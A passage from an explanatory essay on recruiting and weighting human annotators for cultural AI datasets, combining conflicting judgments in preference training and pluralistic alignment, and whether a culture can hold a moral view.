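The miniature gives the national figure directly, but its two minority members are too few to show what the minority thinks. The panel with ten minority members shows this much better. The developer can still estimate the national figure from it by multiplying each group's result by its share of the population and adding the results (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%). This estimate is noisier, about as noisy as one from a miniature of 12 people, because only ten panelists represent the other nine-tenths of the country.

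Choosing typical people is riskier, because researchers may have a particular kind of person in mind. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The study aimed for a city as representative as possible of American life, but also for one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and it left Black residents out of its results. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the whole country.

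American crop statistics illustrate when authorised spokespeople are useful. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose someone of good judgement to estimate the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters didn't need to resemble other farmers, since their job was to know more. By the 1920s their estimates had become a problem, partly because neighbours misled the reporters. The department began asking farmers only about their own farms, so it then mattered a great deal whether the farmers who answered were like those who didn't.

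It matters more that annotators resemble the population when a developer asks for their personal views than when the developer asks what they think their culture's norms are, because each personal view describes only one person.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further and object to using survey statistics at all. They argue that what a group recognises as its own culture usually has little to do with its members' class or education. If so, a panel that describes a shared culture doesn't need to match the population on either. This is a good argument for questions about things nearly all members know, but it doesn't help with the joke, because the minority and the majority differ on it.

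### Ways to find annotators

| Method | Cost | Whom it can reach | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | High | Anyone on the list or map that researchers sample from | Some people refuse or never reply |
| Quotas | Moderate | The kinds of people that the quotas name | Recruiters fill each quota with whoever is easiest to reach |
| Volunteers on a paid platform | Low | People with internet access, spare time and often English | Workers differ from other people in age, gender and schooling |
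| Community partners | Moderate to high, and slow | People who trust the partner, including some who use no platform | The partner's contacts and opinions shape the panel |
| Deliberately chosen dissenters | Low for a few people | People with views that a small random panel would probably miss | The panel exaggerates how common those views are |

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. *Sample Surveys*, an encyclopedia article, compares this to mixing a barrel of apples before taking some out, instead of taking them all from the top. Because researchers know the chances, they can calculate how far off their results are likely to be. However, some of the people selected may refuse to answer, and they may differ from those who agree.

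Quotas cost less, but they only help if the categories predict the answers. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which researchers estimate the average length of people's right arms by measuring people whose left arms are of average length. This works because a person's two arms are almost equally long. Quotas for age, gender and race rely on the same reasoning, but those categories only weakly predict how someone will judge a text. Quotas also leave recruiters free to choose within each category. George Gallup's early opinion polls used quotas, and one historian suggests that the polls reached too few women, immigrants, African Americans and poor people, partly because these groups didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a voter.

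Most annotators come from crowdwork platforms, and the makeup of their workforce differs by country. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which over 60% of American crowdworkers were women, while in most other countries the majority were men. In poorer countries, online crowds tend to over-represent educated young men of high status. A comparison of American and Indian labels can therefore also be a comparison of mostly female and mostly male annotators.

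Platform workers' answers may also not reflect their own opinions. Díaz and colleagues report that workers often assume the person who set the task knows best, and try to answer as that person would. This is a sensible strategy because employers can reject work without paying for it.

Community partners can supply knowledge that training doesn't. In one study that Díaz and colleagues describe, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled tweets by young people involved in gangs. Their labels differed considerably from those of social work graduate students who had trained for the task. But working with communities takes time that their members may not have. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) asked professionals and community members to correct translations of exam questions. The professionals edited 789 questions per language and the community members 362, a gap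 that Singh and colleagues attribute to time and resources.

Developers can also look for people with a particular experience or opinion. Díaz and colleagues imagine a project on toxic tweets that recruits people who have experienced online harassment and drops anyone who doesn't label as "toxic" several tweets that the researchers consider obvious cases. Such a panel would be good at noticing abuse, but it couldn't show how many people in a country find a tweet abusive, because the researchers have removed some people who might disagree.

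### What weighting can and cannot fix

Weighting corrects a panel that has the wrong proportions. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. (In a probability sample, it is 1 divided by the person's chance of selection.)

Suppose 30% of a country's adults have a degree, but a platform supplies 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, and each non-graduate gets 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. If 30% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates object to a text, the raw objection rate is 36% and the weighted rate is 51%.

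The correction makes the result less precise, because 20 people now account for most of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 100² ÷ 256, or about 39, so the weighted panel of 100 is only about as informative as a random sample of 39.

Weighting also assumes that the 20 non-graduates are like other non-graduates. But they joined an online platform and may read English, unlike perhaps most non-graduates in the country. If 80% of the country's non-graduates would object, the true national figure is 65%, and the weighted estimate of 51% is still 14 points too low. Recruiting 10,000 people from the same platform would produce nearly the same wrong estimate with a much smaller margin of error.

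If the panel includes nobody from a group, the developer has no answers from that group to weight and has to use other people's answers instead. If the panel has no villagers, for example, a developer might give extra weight to city-dwellers from the same province, but this assumes that the villagers would have agreed with them.

### Who took part in PRISM and Community Alignment

Two large datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers show what careful recruitment can achieve. Earlier standards were low. In one widely used dataset from Anthropic, 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, most of which came from 28 people.

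For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. They requested 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with regional quotas to keep Europe and North America, where Prolific has most of its workers, from dominating.

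Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Outside Britain and the United States, the average sample per country was about 27 people. If 60% of a random sample of 27 prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, and these samples weren't random.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much the choice of panel matters. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each panel pick its favourite of 21 chatbots, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that the wider population liked less. In the American data, panels of 100 men generally made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of 100.

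Panels of 100 White Americans, however, seemed to choose chatbots that were better for the population as a whole than those mixed panels chose, but worse for non-White people. This is probably because White people were the majority, so an all-White panel measured the majority's taste with less noise. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that excluding minorities had improved the system. No chatbot suited everyone, since even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others.

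Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants to test models trained on their earlier ratings. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences did almost as well as one adapted to each person. This is encouraging for developers who can only build one model, but everyone in the test had contributed to the training data, so the experiment couldn't show how well the pooled model serves people who weren't in PRISM.

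In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) for their Community Alignment dataset. They recruited through a data-labelling platform, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. They instructed annotators to give only their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value.

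A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this subset "representative", although PRISM uses that word for samples matched on the same three characteristics. They use the word only for a separate survey by the polling company YouGov, which recruited 3,000 adults per country and also matched them on education and region. Even that survey was available in India only in Hindi and English, so it missed people who read only Tamil or Bengali.

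Recruiting representative annotators isn't enough if the answers they choose from express similar values. In the YouGov survey, people in all five countries varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, but 21 chatbots wrote mostly secular ones. When researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so annotators who would have preferred a traditional answer usually couldn't choose one. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

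### How many people are enough?

As in the earlier example of the pirate joke, a random panel of five often gives the minority's answer or includes nobody from a small group. Larger panels reduce both risks. These figures are for a country that splits 60 to 40 on a question:

| Size of random panel | Chance that the panel's majority gives the minority's answer | Chance that a group forming 10% of the population is absent |
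|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 59% |
| 11 | 25% | 31% |
| 25 | 15% | 7% |
| 51 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 101 | 2% | under 0.01% |

If a population splits 60 to 40 on a label, it takes about 65 randomly chosen annotators to bring the risk that their majority differs from the population's below 5%. For a 52 to 48 split it takes about 1,700, though a developer may not need to know which side of such an even split is larger.

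Including one member of a minority is also a low standard. For a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 10% of the population, a randomly selected panel needs 29 people, and for at least five members it needs about 90. Recruiting five members directly is much cheaper.

*JuICE* had ten annotators each for the United States, South Korea and Indonesia, and 14 for Bangladesh, mostly from universities and Prolific. Two of them checked each AI-written text for errors. Even a random sample of ten Indonesians would have a 35% chance of including nobody from a given tenth of the population.

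A larger panel is also necessary for comparing countries. The reliability formula used earlier for value surveys gives the share of variation in panel averages that reflects real differences between countries. Rearranging it gives the number of people needed per country:

people needed = reliability × (1 − ICC) ÷ [(1 − reliability) × ICC]

At an ICC of 0.10, a reliability of 0.90 takes 0.90 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10) = 81 people.

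| Country's share of the variation (ICC) | Reliability with five people | People needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (sexuality) | 0.69 | 20 |
| 0.26 (religion) | 0.64 | 26 |
| 0.17 (migration) | 0.51 | 44 |
| 0.10 (low end of the usual range) | 0.36 | 81 |

Panels can be smaller on subjects where countries differ more. Twenty people per country are enough to compare attitudes to sexuality, but on a subject with an ICC of 0.10, almost two-thirds of the variation between five-person panels would come from who was chosen for them.

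These numbers apply if researchers draw people at random and independently within each country, people disagree about equally in every country, and the panel's answer is an average rather than a majority vote. They also depend on an ICC from value surveys applying to the annotators' task, which may be optimistic. In the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected from about 200 people per country, lasting differences between individuals accounted for nearly 14 times as much variation as country did. At that ratio, a reliability of 0.90 requires about 120 people per country, however many texts each person rates.

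### More annotators or more items?

With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between collecting more judgments of each item and covering more items. Suppose there is money for 10,000 judgments of posts like those in CREHate, where about half of all judgments are "hate" and agreement is 0.40 after correcting for chance. About 40% of the variation then lies between posts and 60% between people judging the same post. If a different person makes each judgment, the typical errors (standard errors) are:

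| Design | Error in the share calling one post hateful | Error in the overall share of "hate" judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 posts, one person each | 39 points | 0.5 points |
| 2,000 posts, five people each | 17 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 posts, 100 people each | 4 points | 3.2 points |

Covering more posts is better for estimating an average across all of them and usually for training a classifier to handle many kinds of post, but finding which posts divide a country works better with more people judging each one. With one person per post, a developer can't tell whether a surprising label comes from a contested post or an unusual annotator.

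The advantage of covering more posts also depends on having many annotators. If the same five people judged all 2,000 posts and happened to be strict, the overall figure would be too high, and adding another 2,000 posts wouldn't correct it.

Almost every prompt in PRISM has only one annotator, because participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues could compare reactions to the same question only where several people had happened to ask it, as when fourteen people, half of them religious, asked whether God exists. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote some prompts themselves and also judged a shared set, which gave 2,582 prompts at least ten annotators each. Ten annotators are enough to show that a prompt is contested, but too few to measure how much people disagree. If six out of ten prefer one answer, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way.

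A developer can also spend the money in two stages. Three people could judge every item, and a much larger panel could then judge the items they disagreed on, plus a random selection of the rest. The random selection is necessary because three people will sometimes agree by chance. On a question that splits the population 60 to 40, a panel of three is unanimous 28% of the time.

### What a dataset should disclose

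Other researchers can't judge whether a panel suited its purpose unless its developers describe it. Díaz and colleagues propose a standard set of questions for developers to answer when they publish a dataset. Several of these concern the annotators:

- Which platform did the developers use, and how much did they pay?
- Did they choose people by age, gender or other characteristics, and what was the resulting mix?
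- Did they favour or screen out any perspectives, and how?
- What exact instructions did annotators receive?
- Does the panel include the communities that a system trained on the data could affect?
- How do individual answers relate to the final labels?

For a cultural dataset, developers should also report where annotators live, how long they have lived there and which languages they speak, since emigrants and residents may judge differently. They should state whether they asked annotators for their own views or for what they perceive as the norm, how many people judged each item, and how many items each person judged. A total such as "3,603 annotators" doesn't show how many opinions each item received. Where possible, developers should also report how many people declined or dropped out.

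It also helps to name the people the method could not have reached. For example, "Indians with internet access who read Hindi or English" is much more informative than "Indian annotators".

However, publishing each annotator's age, gender, education and home region may be enough to identify them in a panel of ten, and their answers may reveal what they think about religion or the government. Díaz and colleagues warn about this risk, and about projects that collect data from marginalised people without benefiting them. Developers can reduce the risk of identification by using broad categories and publishing separate totals for each characteristic. But other researchers then can't check whether, say, older women disagreed with everyone else, so developers may need to run such comparisons themselves before removing the details.

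## How should conflicting judgments be combined?

The best way to combine judgments depends on the purpose. If everyone has to accept the same answer, a rule based partly on how strongly people feel can produce a compromise that a majority vote would not. If a chatbot can give different answers to different people, or several answers at once, its developers may not need to choose one judgment over the others.

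Suppose a guest asks a chatbot whether to start eating before the host does, and a hundred people from the guest's city rate three possible replies from 0 to 10:

| Reply | Rating from 60 people | Rating from the other 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Wait for the host | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B: Ask the host whether to start | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| C: Start while the food is hot | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

These are personal views, so giving more weight to competent informants wouldn't settle the matter.

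If each person votes for their favourite, A wins with 60 votes to 40 for C and none for B. The Borda count uses everyone's full ranking, giving two points to each person's favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A wins again, with 120 points to 100 for B and 80 for C. But B has the highest average rating. B is also best for whichever group is worse off, because neither group rates it below 7, while A and C each get a 0 from one group.

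Averaging assumes that ratings are comparable between people, so that one person's 8 means as much as another's. If each point from the sixty represented three times as much satisfaction as a point from the forty, A would beat B by 18.0 to 17.2. Protecting the worse-off group also requires comparing people, to know who is worse off. Majority voting and the Borda count use only each person's own ranking, so they don't reflect that the sixty only slightly prefer A to B while the forty much prefer B to A.

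### What ordinary preference training does

Developers usually train chatbots on comparisons between two replies instead of ratings. They first fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices:

chance that a rater picks A over B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))

They then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores. The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect one set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the effect of "hidden context", meaning differences among raters that the reward model has no data on. It proves that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank replies in the same order as the Borda count.

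In the example, 60% of people pick A over B, 60% pick A over C and 60% pick B over C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. Training would therefore push the chatbot toward A, which forty people rated 0.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. Suppose all hundred people had rated B at 1, and A and C as before. Every comparison would come out the same, but A would now have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone. Preference training does give that ranking if raters' differences follow the same pattern for every reply. In the original example they don't, because the two groups are ten points apart on A and C but only one point apart on B.

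The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but may be very costly for poorer ones. But the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

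The result can also depend on which replies the developers compare. Suppose they add a clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. There are now four replies, and first place is worth three points. B gets 200 points and A gets 180, so B wins even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the forty pretended to prefer B to C, B would win the original contest by 121 points to 120, and they would get a reply they rate 7 instead of one they rate 0. Misreporting can also change which reply has the highest average. If the sixty rated B at 5 instead of 8, its average would fall to 5.8 and A would win.

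As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that hidden differences may be affecting the ratings, and developers can then favour replies that score well even at the low end of their range. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe reply higher 25% of the time, while a model that used the low end of the range did so 13% of the time. The second model was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness (66% accuracy against 68%). But it also learns only from comparisons, so it couldn't distinguish people who rate B at 7 or 8 from people who all rate it at 1.

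### Majority labels and label distributions

If annotators each choose one reply, the majority label is A, and the label distribution is 60% for A, 0% for B and 40% for C. Developers can train a model on these shares with the following penalty, called cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(sum, over all the options, of share × ln(model's probability for that option))

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares. In the example, it is 0.67 for a model that gives A 60% and C 40%, and 1.23 for a model that gives A 95% and C 5%. Training on the majority label would instead reward the model for giving A 100%.

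Still, a label distribution doesn't show who disagreed, as Prabhakaran and colleagues point out. It also records only first choices, so B gets 0% even though everyone finds it acceptable.

The choice of method can affect how a model behaves. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 chatbot replies, with about three people per reply. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models, handling disagreement in five ways:

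| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement probably did worst because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, which left little to train on. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain everything, though, since averaging reduced toxicity much more than a majority vote did, and both leave one rating per reply. Raters used a five-point scale, so an average keeps some information about how strongly they felt.

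However, Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, using another AI model as the judge. They didn't test whether the people who would have lost a majority vote preferred the resulting models.

### Predicting each annotator and choosing a jury

Developers can put off choosing a rule by predicting every annotator's answer separately, since any of the rules above can later be applied to the predictions. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. In one, a shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and each annotator has their own final layer that turns those numbers into a predicted answer. This design becomes unwieldy with thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few texts. The other design learns a short list of numbers for each annotator and feeds it, along with the text, into a single network.

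Jury learning uses these predictions to let a developer decide whose views count. The method, from Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, works as follows:

1. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men.
2. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new text and averages the predictions.
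4. It repeats this with many juries and uses the median result. It also reports how many juries would have decided differently.

Suppose a jury of twelve has seven members from the sixty and five from the forty. If jurors vote for their favourite reply, A wins by seven votes to five. With four members from the sixty and eight from the forty, C wins by eight to four. But if the jury averages its ratings, B wins both times, as it does for any jury with three to eight members from the forty. The developer therefore has to choose both a jury and a rule, and even a balanced jury can fail to choose the compromise reply if it only counts first choices.

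Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. Using the juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that gave one prediction for everyone.

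The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not whether the new decisions were better. Adding women to a jury also won't necessarily change its opinions, although the system does predict each woman's views individually rather than assuming that all women think alike. The jurors never read the comment, so the verdict depends on the system's predictions of their views. If it mispredicts many jurors in the same way, it will return the wrong verdict no matter how many juries it draws.

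### Protecting the worst-served group

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss a family of rules that range from maximising the average to helping whoever is worst off:

welfare = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. Low ratings matter more as α increases, until only the lowest rating counts. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the geometric mean takes its place.)

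B wins at every value of α in the original example. If the forty had rated B at 2 instead of 7, A would win on the average, by 6.0 to 5.6. But B would still win at α = 0.5, by 5.1 to 3.6, because the formula gives more weight to A's zeros. Choosing α means deciding how much the majority should give up to spare the minority a bad outcome.

Choosing the reply whose lowest rating is highest can give one person a veto. Suppose all hundred people rate a fourth reply, D, at 3, while one person rates B at 2 and the other 99 rate it at 7 or 8. This rule would choose D over B. Developers can avoid this by averaging ratings within groups and choosing the reply whose lowest group average is highest. The result then depends on how they define the groups, and the average for a small group may be mostly noise.

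### Three forms of pluralism

All of these rules choose one reply. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement instead:

- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable answers. The chatbot would explain why some people wait, why others start at once, and that the guest could ask. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable.
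- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting to a chosen perspective. The chatbot would recommend A to a user who values formality and C to one who doesn't.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the population's spread of answers. If people each give their favourite, the chatbot would recommend A in 60% of conversations and C in 40%.

Matching the population's spread is useful for simulating a survey but can produce poor advice. If all hundred people asked the chatbot, the sixty would get their favourite reply 60% of the time and the forty would get theirs 40% of the time. The average rating would be 5.2, lower than if everyone got A. With perfect steering, everyone would rate their reply 10. But if the chatbot had to guess each user's group and was right 67% of the time, which is how often a guess based on race would have been right in the lynching conversation, the average would be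 6.7. Giving everyone B would earn a higher average, and asking users what they want might be better still.

#### Showing the range

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many viewpoints a model's reply covers. They asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions, had them vote on one another's statements, and used the votes to group participants with similar views. Participants also rated how well replies from eight models represented their own perspective. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

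Each model's average coverage was between 35% and 41%, compared with 17% for a hypothetical reply that covered just one viewpoint. All eight models' replies together covered only 69%. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models did worse than a reply that covered only the largest group's viewpoint. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

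A good compromise can score badly on this measure. Everyone in the example accepts B, but the sixty might say that "ask the host" doesn't represent their belief that guests should wait, and the forty might feel the same about their view. And a reply that covers every viewpoint doesn't tell the guest what to do.

Training can widen the range of viewpoints that models present. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, so developers don't need a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once users revealed their own beliefs. So a guest who tells a model that waiting seems silly may hear less about why other people wait.

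#### Adapting to a perspective

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models adapted to examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, before and after the usual training to follow instructions. The training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven.

Their alternative is to train a model on many people's varied answers, so that it learns to keep several possibilities open until the examples narrow them down. On World Values Survey answers kept out of the training data, three models trained this way used individuals' earlier answers to predict later ones correctly 42 to 44% of the time. The ordinary instruction-trained versions were correct 39 to 41% of the time.

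#### Matching the spread

In the tests by Sorensen and colleagues, models usually matched people's answers less closely after training on human preferences or instructions. One model's distance from Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 means an exact match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more favourable explanation for a similar loss of variety in open-ended answers. It finds that trained models leave out irrelevant material and combine several views in one longer reply, so replies differ less from each other but each contains more. Coverage can still be low, since a reply can mention two viewpoints and omit four.

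Training on survey percentages can reverse some of the loss. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on the share of Americans who gave each answer. On questions it had not seen, the trained model's average distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. Changing only how evenly the untrained model spread its probabilities reduced the distance to 0.17, so perhaps half of the improvement required no new knowledge about what people think. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also lost its creative ability.

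A model can closely match a population's overall answers and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the national share of 50% exactly right.

### When only one decision is possible

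A platform has to either keep a post or delete it, and Gordon and colleagues point out that no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree about which posts are toxic. Letting readers set their own filters works if the harm is mainly to the reader, but not if a post reveals someone's home address, because that person is in danger whatever filter they use. A single decision for everyone is therefore unavoidable when an action can't be divided and affects people who didn't choose it.

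Advice usually doesn't require a single answer. Guests who ask about dinner can read several views and make different choices. Developers sometimes settle on one answer too early, by training on majority labels when the finished system could have offered several. Testing encourages this because, as Fleisig and colleagues note, even researchers who model disagreement usually score their systems against majority labels. A chatbot that had learned all hundred people's ratings would score best on such a test by always replying A.

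Even a single decision can be an option that nobody proposed at first. For example, a platform could put a post behind a warning, which might appeal to both sides as B does. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes two systems that search for such options. One learned how to redistribute money in an economic game by maximising simulated votes, and its policy then won a majority of votes from new players. The other wrote statements on a group's behalf and used the participants' rankings to improve them. The voting rule still matters when people choose among the results, because adding B to the list doesn't help if only first choices count.

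### Does preserving every view preserve error and prejudice?

A label distribution keeps annotators' mistakes, which majority voting is partly meant to remove. Suppose 95% of people find a text offensive, but a fifth of annotators are careless and answer by tossing a coin. About 14% of the labels would then say the text isn't offensive, instead of 5%. A model trained on these shares would learn nearly three times as much dissent as exists, whereas the majority label would almost certainly be correct.

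Prejudice is harder to deal with than random error because an annotator who sincerely thinks a slur is harmless will say so every time. If a tenth of the population agrees, a model that matches the population's answers will call the slur harmless in about a tenth of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that showing every view can create false balance by making a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

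To reduce careless errors, Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding control items so clear-cut that reasonable people wouldn't disagree about them, and checking how long annotators take and whether they answer similar questions consistently. If a developer can estimate how many annotators are guessing, they can correct the shares. In the example, subtracting the 10 points of dissent that come from coin tosses leaves 4, and dividing that by 0.8 gives the true 5%. But control items can also screen out people who sincerely disagree.

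The best reply to the objection about prejudice is that majority voting doesn't remove it either. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. They may belong to the group that a text insults and recognise an insult that others miss. In that case the average answer is the prejudiced one, and a majority vote would discard the answer that shows this.

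Developers can keep a judgment in a dataset without acting on it. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should behave. For example, a developer can record that 10% of people consider a slur harmless and still train a chatbot not to use it. To limit false balance, the chatbot's answers can include roughly how many people hold each view they describe.

Developers who do this still have to decide which views are reasonable enough for a chatbot to present. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support, optionally with extra restrictions for safety. A threshold of 15% would exclude the view that the slur is harmless if 10% of people held it, but admit it if 20% did. It would also exclude the sincere objection of a religious minority that makes up 10% of the country. A developer who wants to exclude the first view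 and include the second can't rely on popularity and needs a moral reason.

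## Can a culture hold a moral view when its members disagree?

A culture can have a norm that most of its members privately reject, because a norm depends on what people expect of each other as well as on what they believe. It is much harder to show that such a norm makes anything morally right or wrong, which is what cultural relativists claim.

People often attribute views to divided groups. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association sent the United Nations a statement that values are relative to the culture they come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that many members disagreed with it. It was still the association's statement, because its board could issue one. A culture has no board, so it is less clear what would make a view the culture's own.

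### Four ways to hold a view

Imagine a community of 1,000 adults who are divided over arranged marriage. Asked in private, 400 say that parents should choose whom their children marry, and 600 say that children should choose for themselves. Most of the 600 still follow the custom in their own families, because they expect their neighbours to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. People rarely discuss the subject outside the family, and the community has never taken a position on it. Its religious law requires the bride and groom to consent but doesn't specify who should choose.

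The simplest way to find the community's view is to count opinions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account, in which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On this account, the community believes that children should choose.

Counting opinions leaves out the pressure that keeps the custom going. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by people's expectations. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, she and Sontuoso write that people prefer to follow a norm if they believe both that others will follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. *Habits of the Mind* (Bicchieri 2012) requires only a "sufficient percentage" of the population to have this preference. The community therefore has a norm that parents choose, although 600 people privately reject it. If those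 people found out how many of their neighbours agreed with them, the norm could collapse without anyone changing their mind about marriage.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert also rejects the summative account. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), she argues that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it, whatever each of them thinks privately. Suppose a community assembly had openly agreed that children should choose. A member who later said that parents should choose could expect a rebuke, perhaps even from someone who privately agreed, unless they added that they were "speaking personally". In *Remarks on collective belief* (1994), Gilbert explains such rebukes by arguing that members are jointly committed to believe something "as a body", which obliges them not to speak against it in certain ways.

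Committing to a view as a body may sound more like keeping up a public position than believing it. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* raises this worry and proposes that members must instead be jointly committed to the view as true. The invented community has no view under either version, because its members have never committed to any view together.

A group can also hold a view because its institutions or authoritative texts state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* notes that "morality" can refer to a code of conduct that a society or a religion puts forward. Such a code can exist even if few people follow it. For example, the kosher rules would still exist if most Jews ignored them.

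| What it means for the community to hold a view | Its view of arranged marriage |
|---|---|
| Most members believe it | Children should choose |
| Enough members expect each other to comply | Parents should choose |
| Members are jointly committed to it | None |
| Its authoritative text states it | Either may choose, but both partners must consent |

These answers are compatible because they address different questions. A campaigner looking for allies needs to know what people privately believe, while a daughter thinking of refusing a marriage match needs to know what her neighbours expect. Cultural consensus theory addresses a third question, whether people's responses fit a single answer key.

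The second row describes a moral view, and not just a custom like using a certain fork, because each neighbour thinks the others would consider refusal wrong. The community therefore treats refusal as wrong even though most of its members don't think it is.

### Relativism needs to know whose code counts

The claims so far are about which moral views a group holds. Relativists also claim that moral truth depends on those views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines relativism as the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. In *Relativism*, Kagan says this implies, roughly, that people ought to conform to the code of their own society.

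Relativists believe that even the most basic moral principles can differ from one group to another. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker claim that the right action depends on the situation, for example that dancing at a funeral is wrong only where it is disrespectful.

For the invented community, they would have to say whether the code that counts is what most people believe or the prevailing norm. Under the first, parents act wrongly when they choose, and under the second, a daughter acts wrongly when she refuses.

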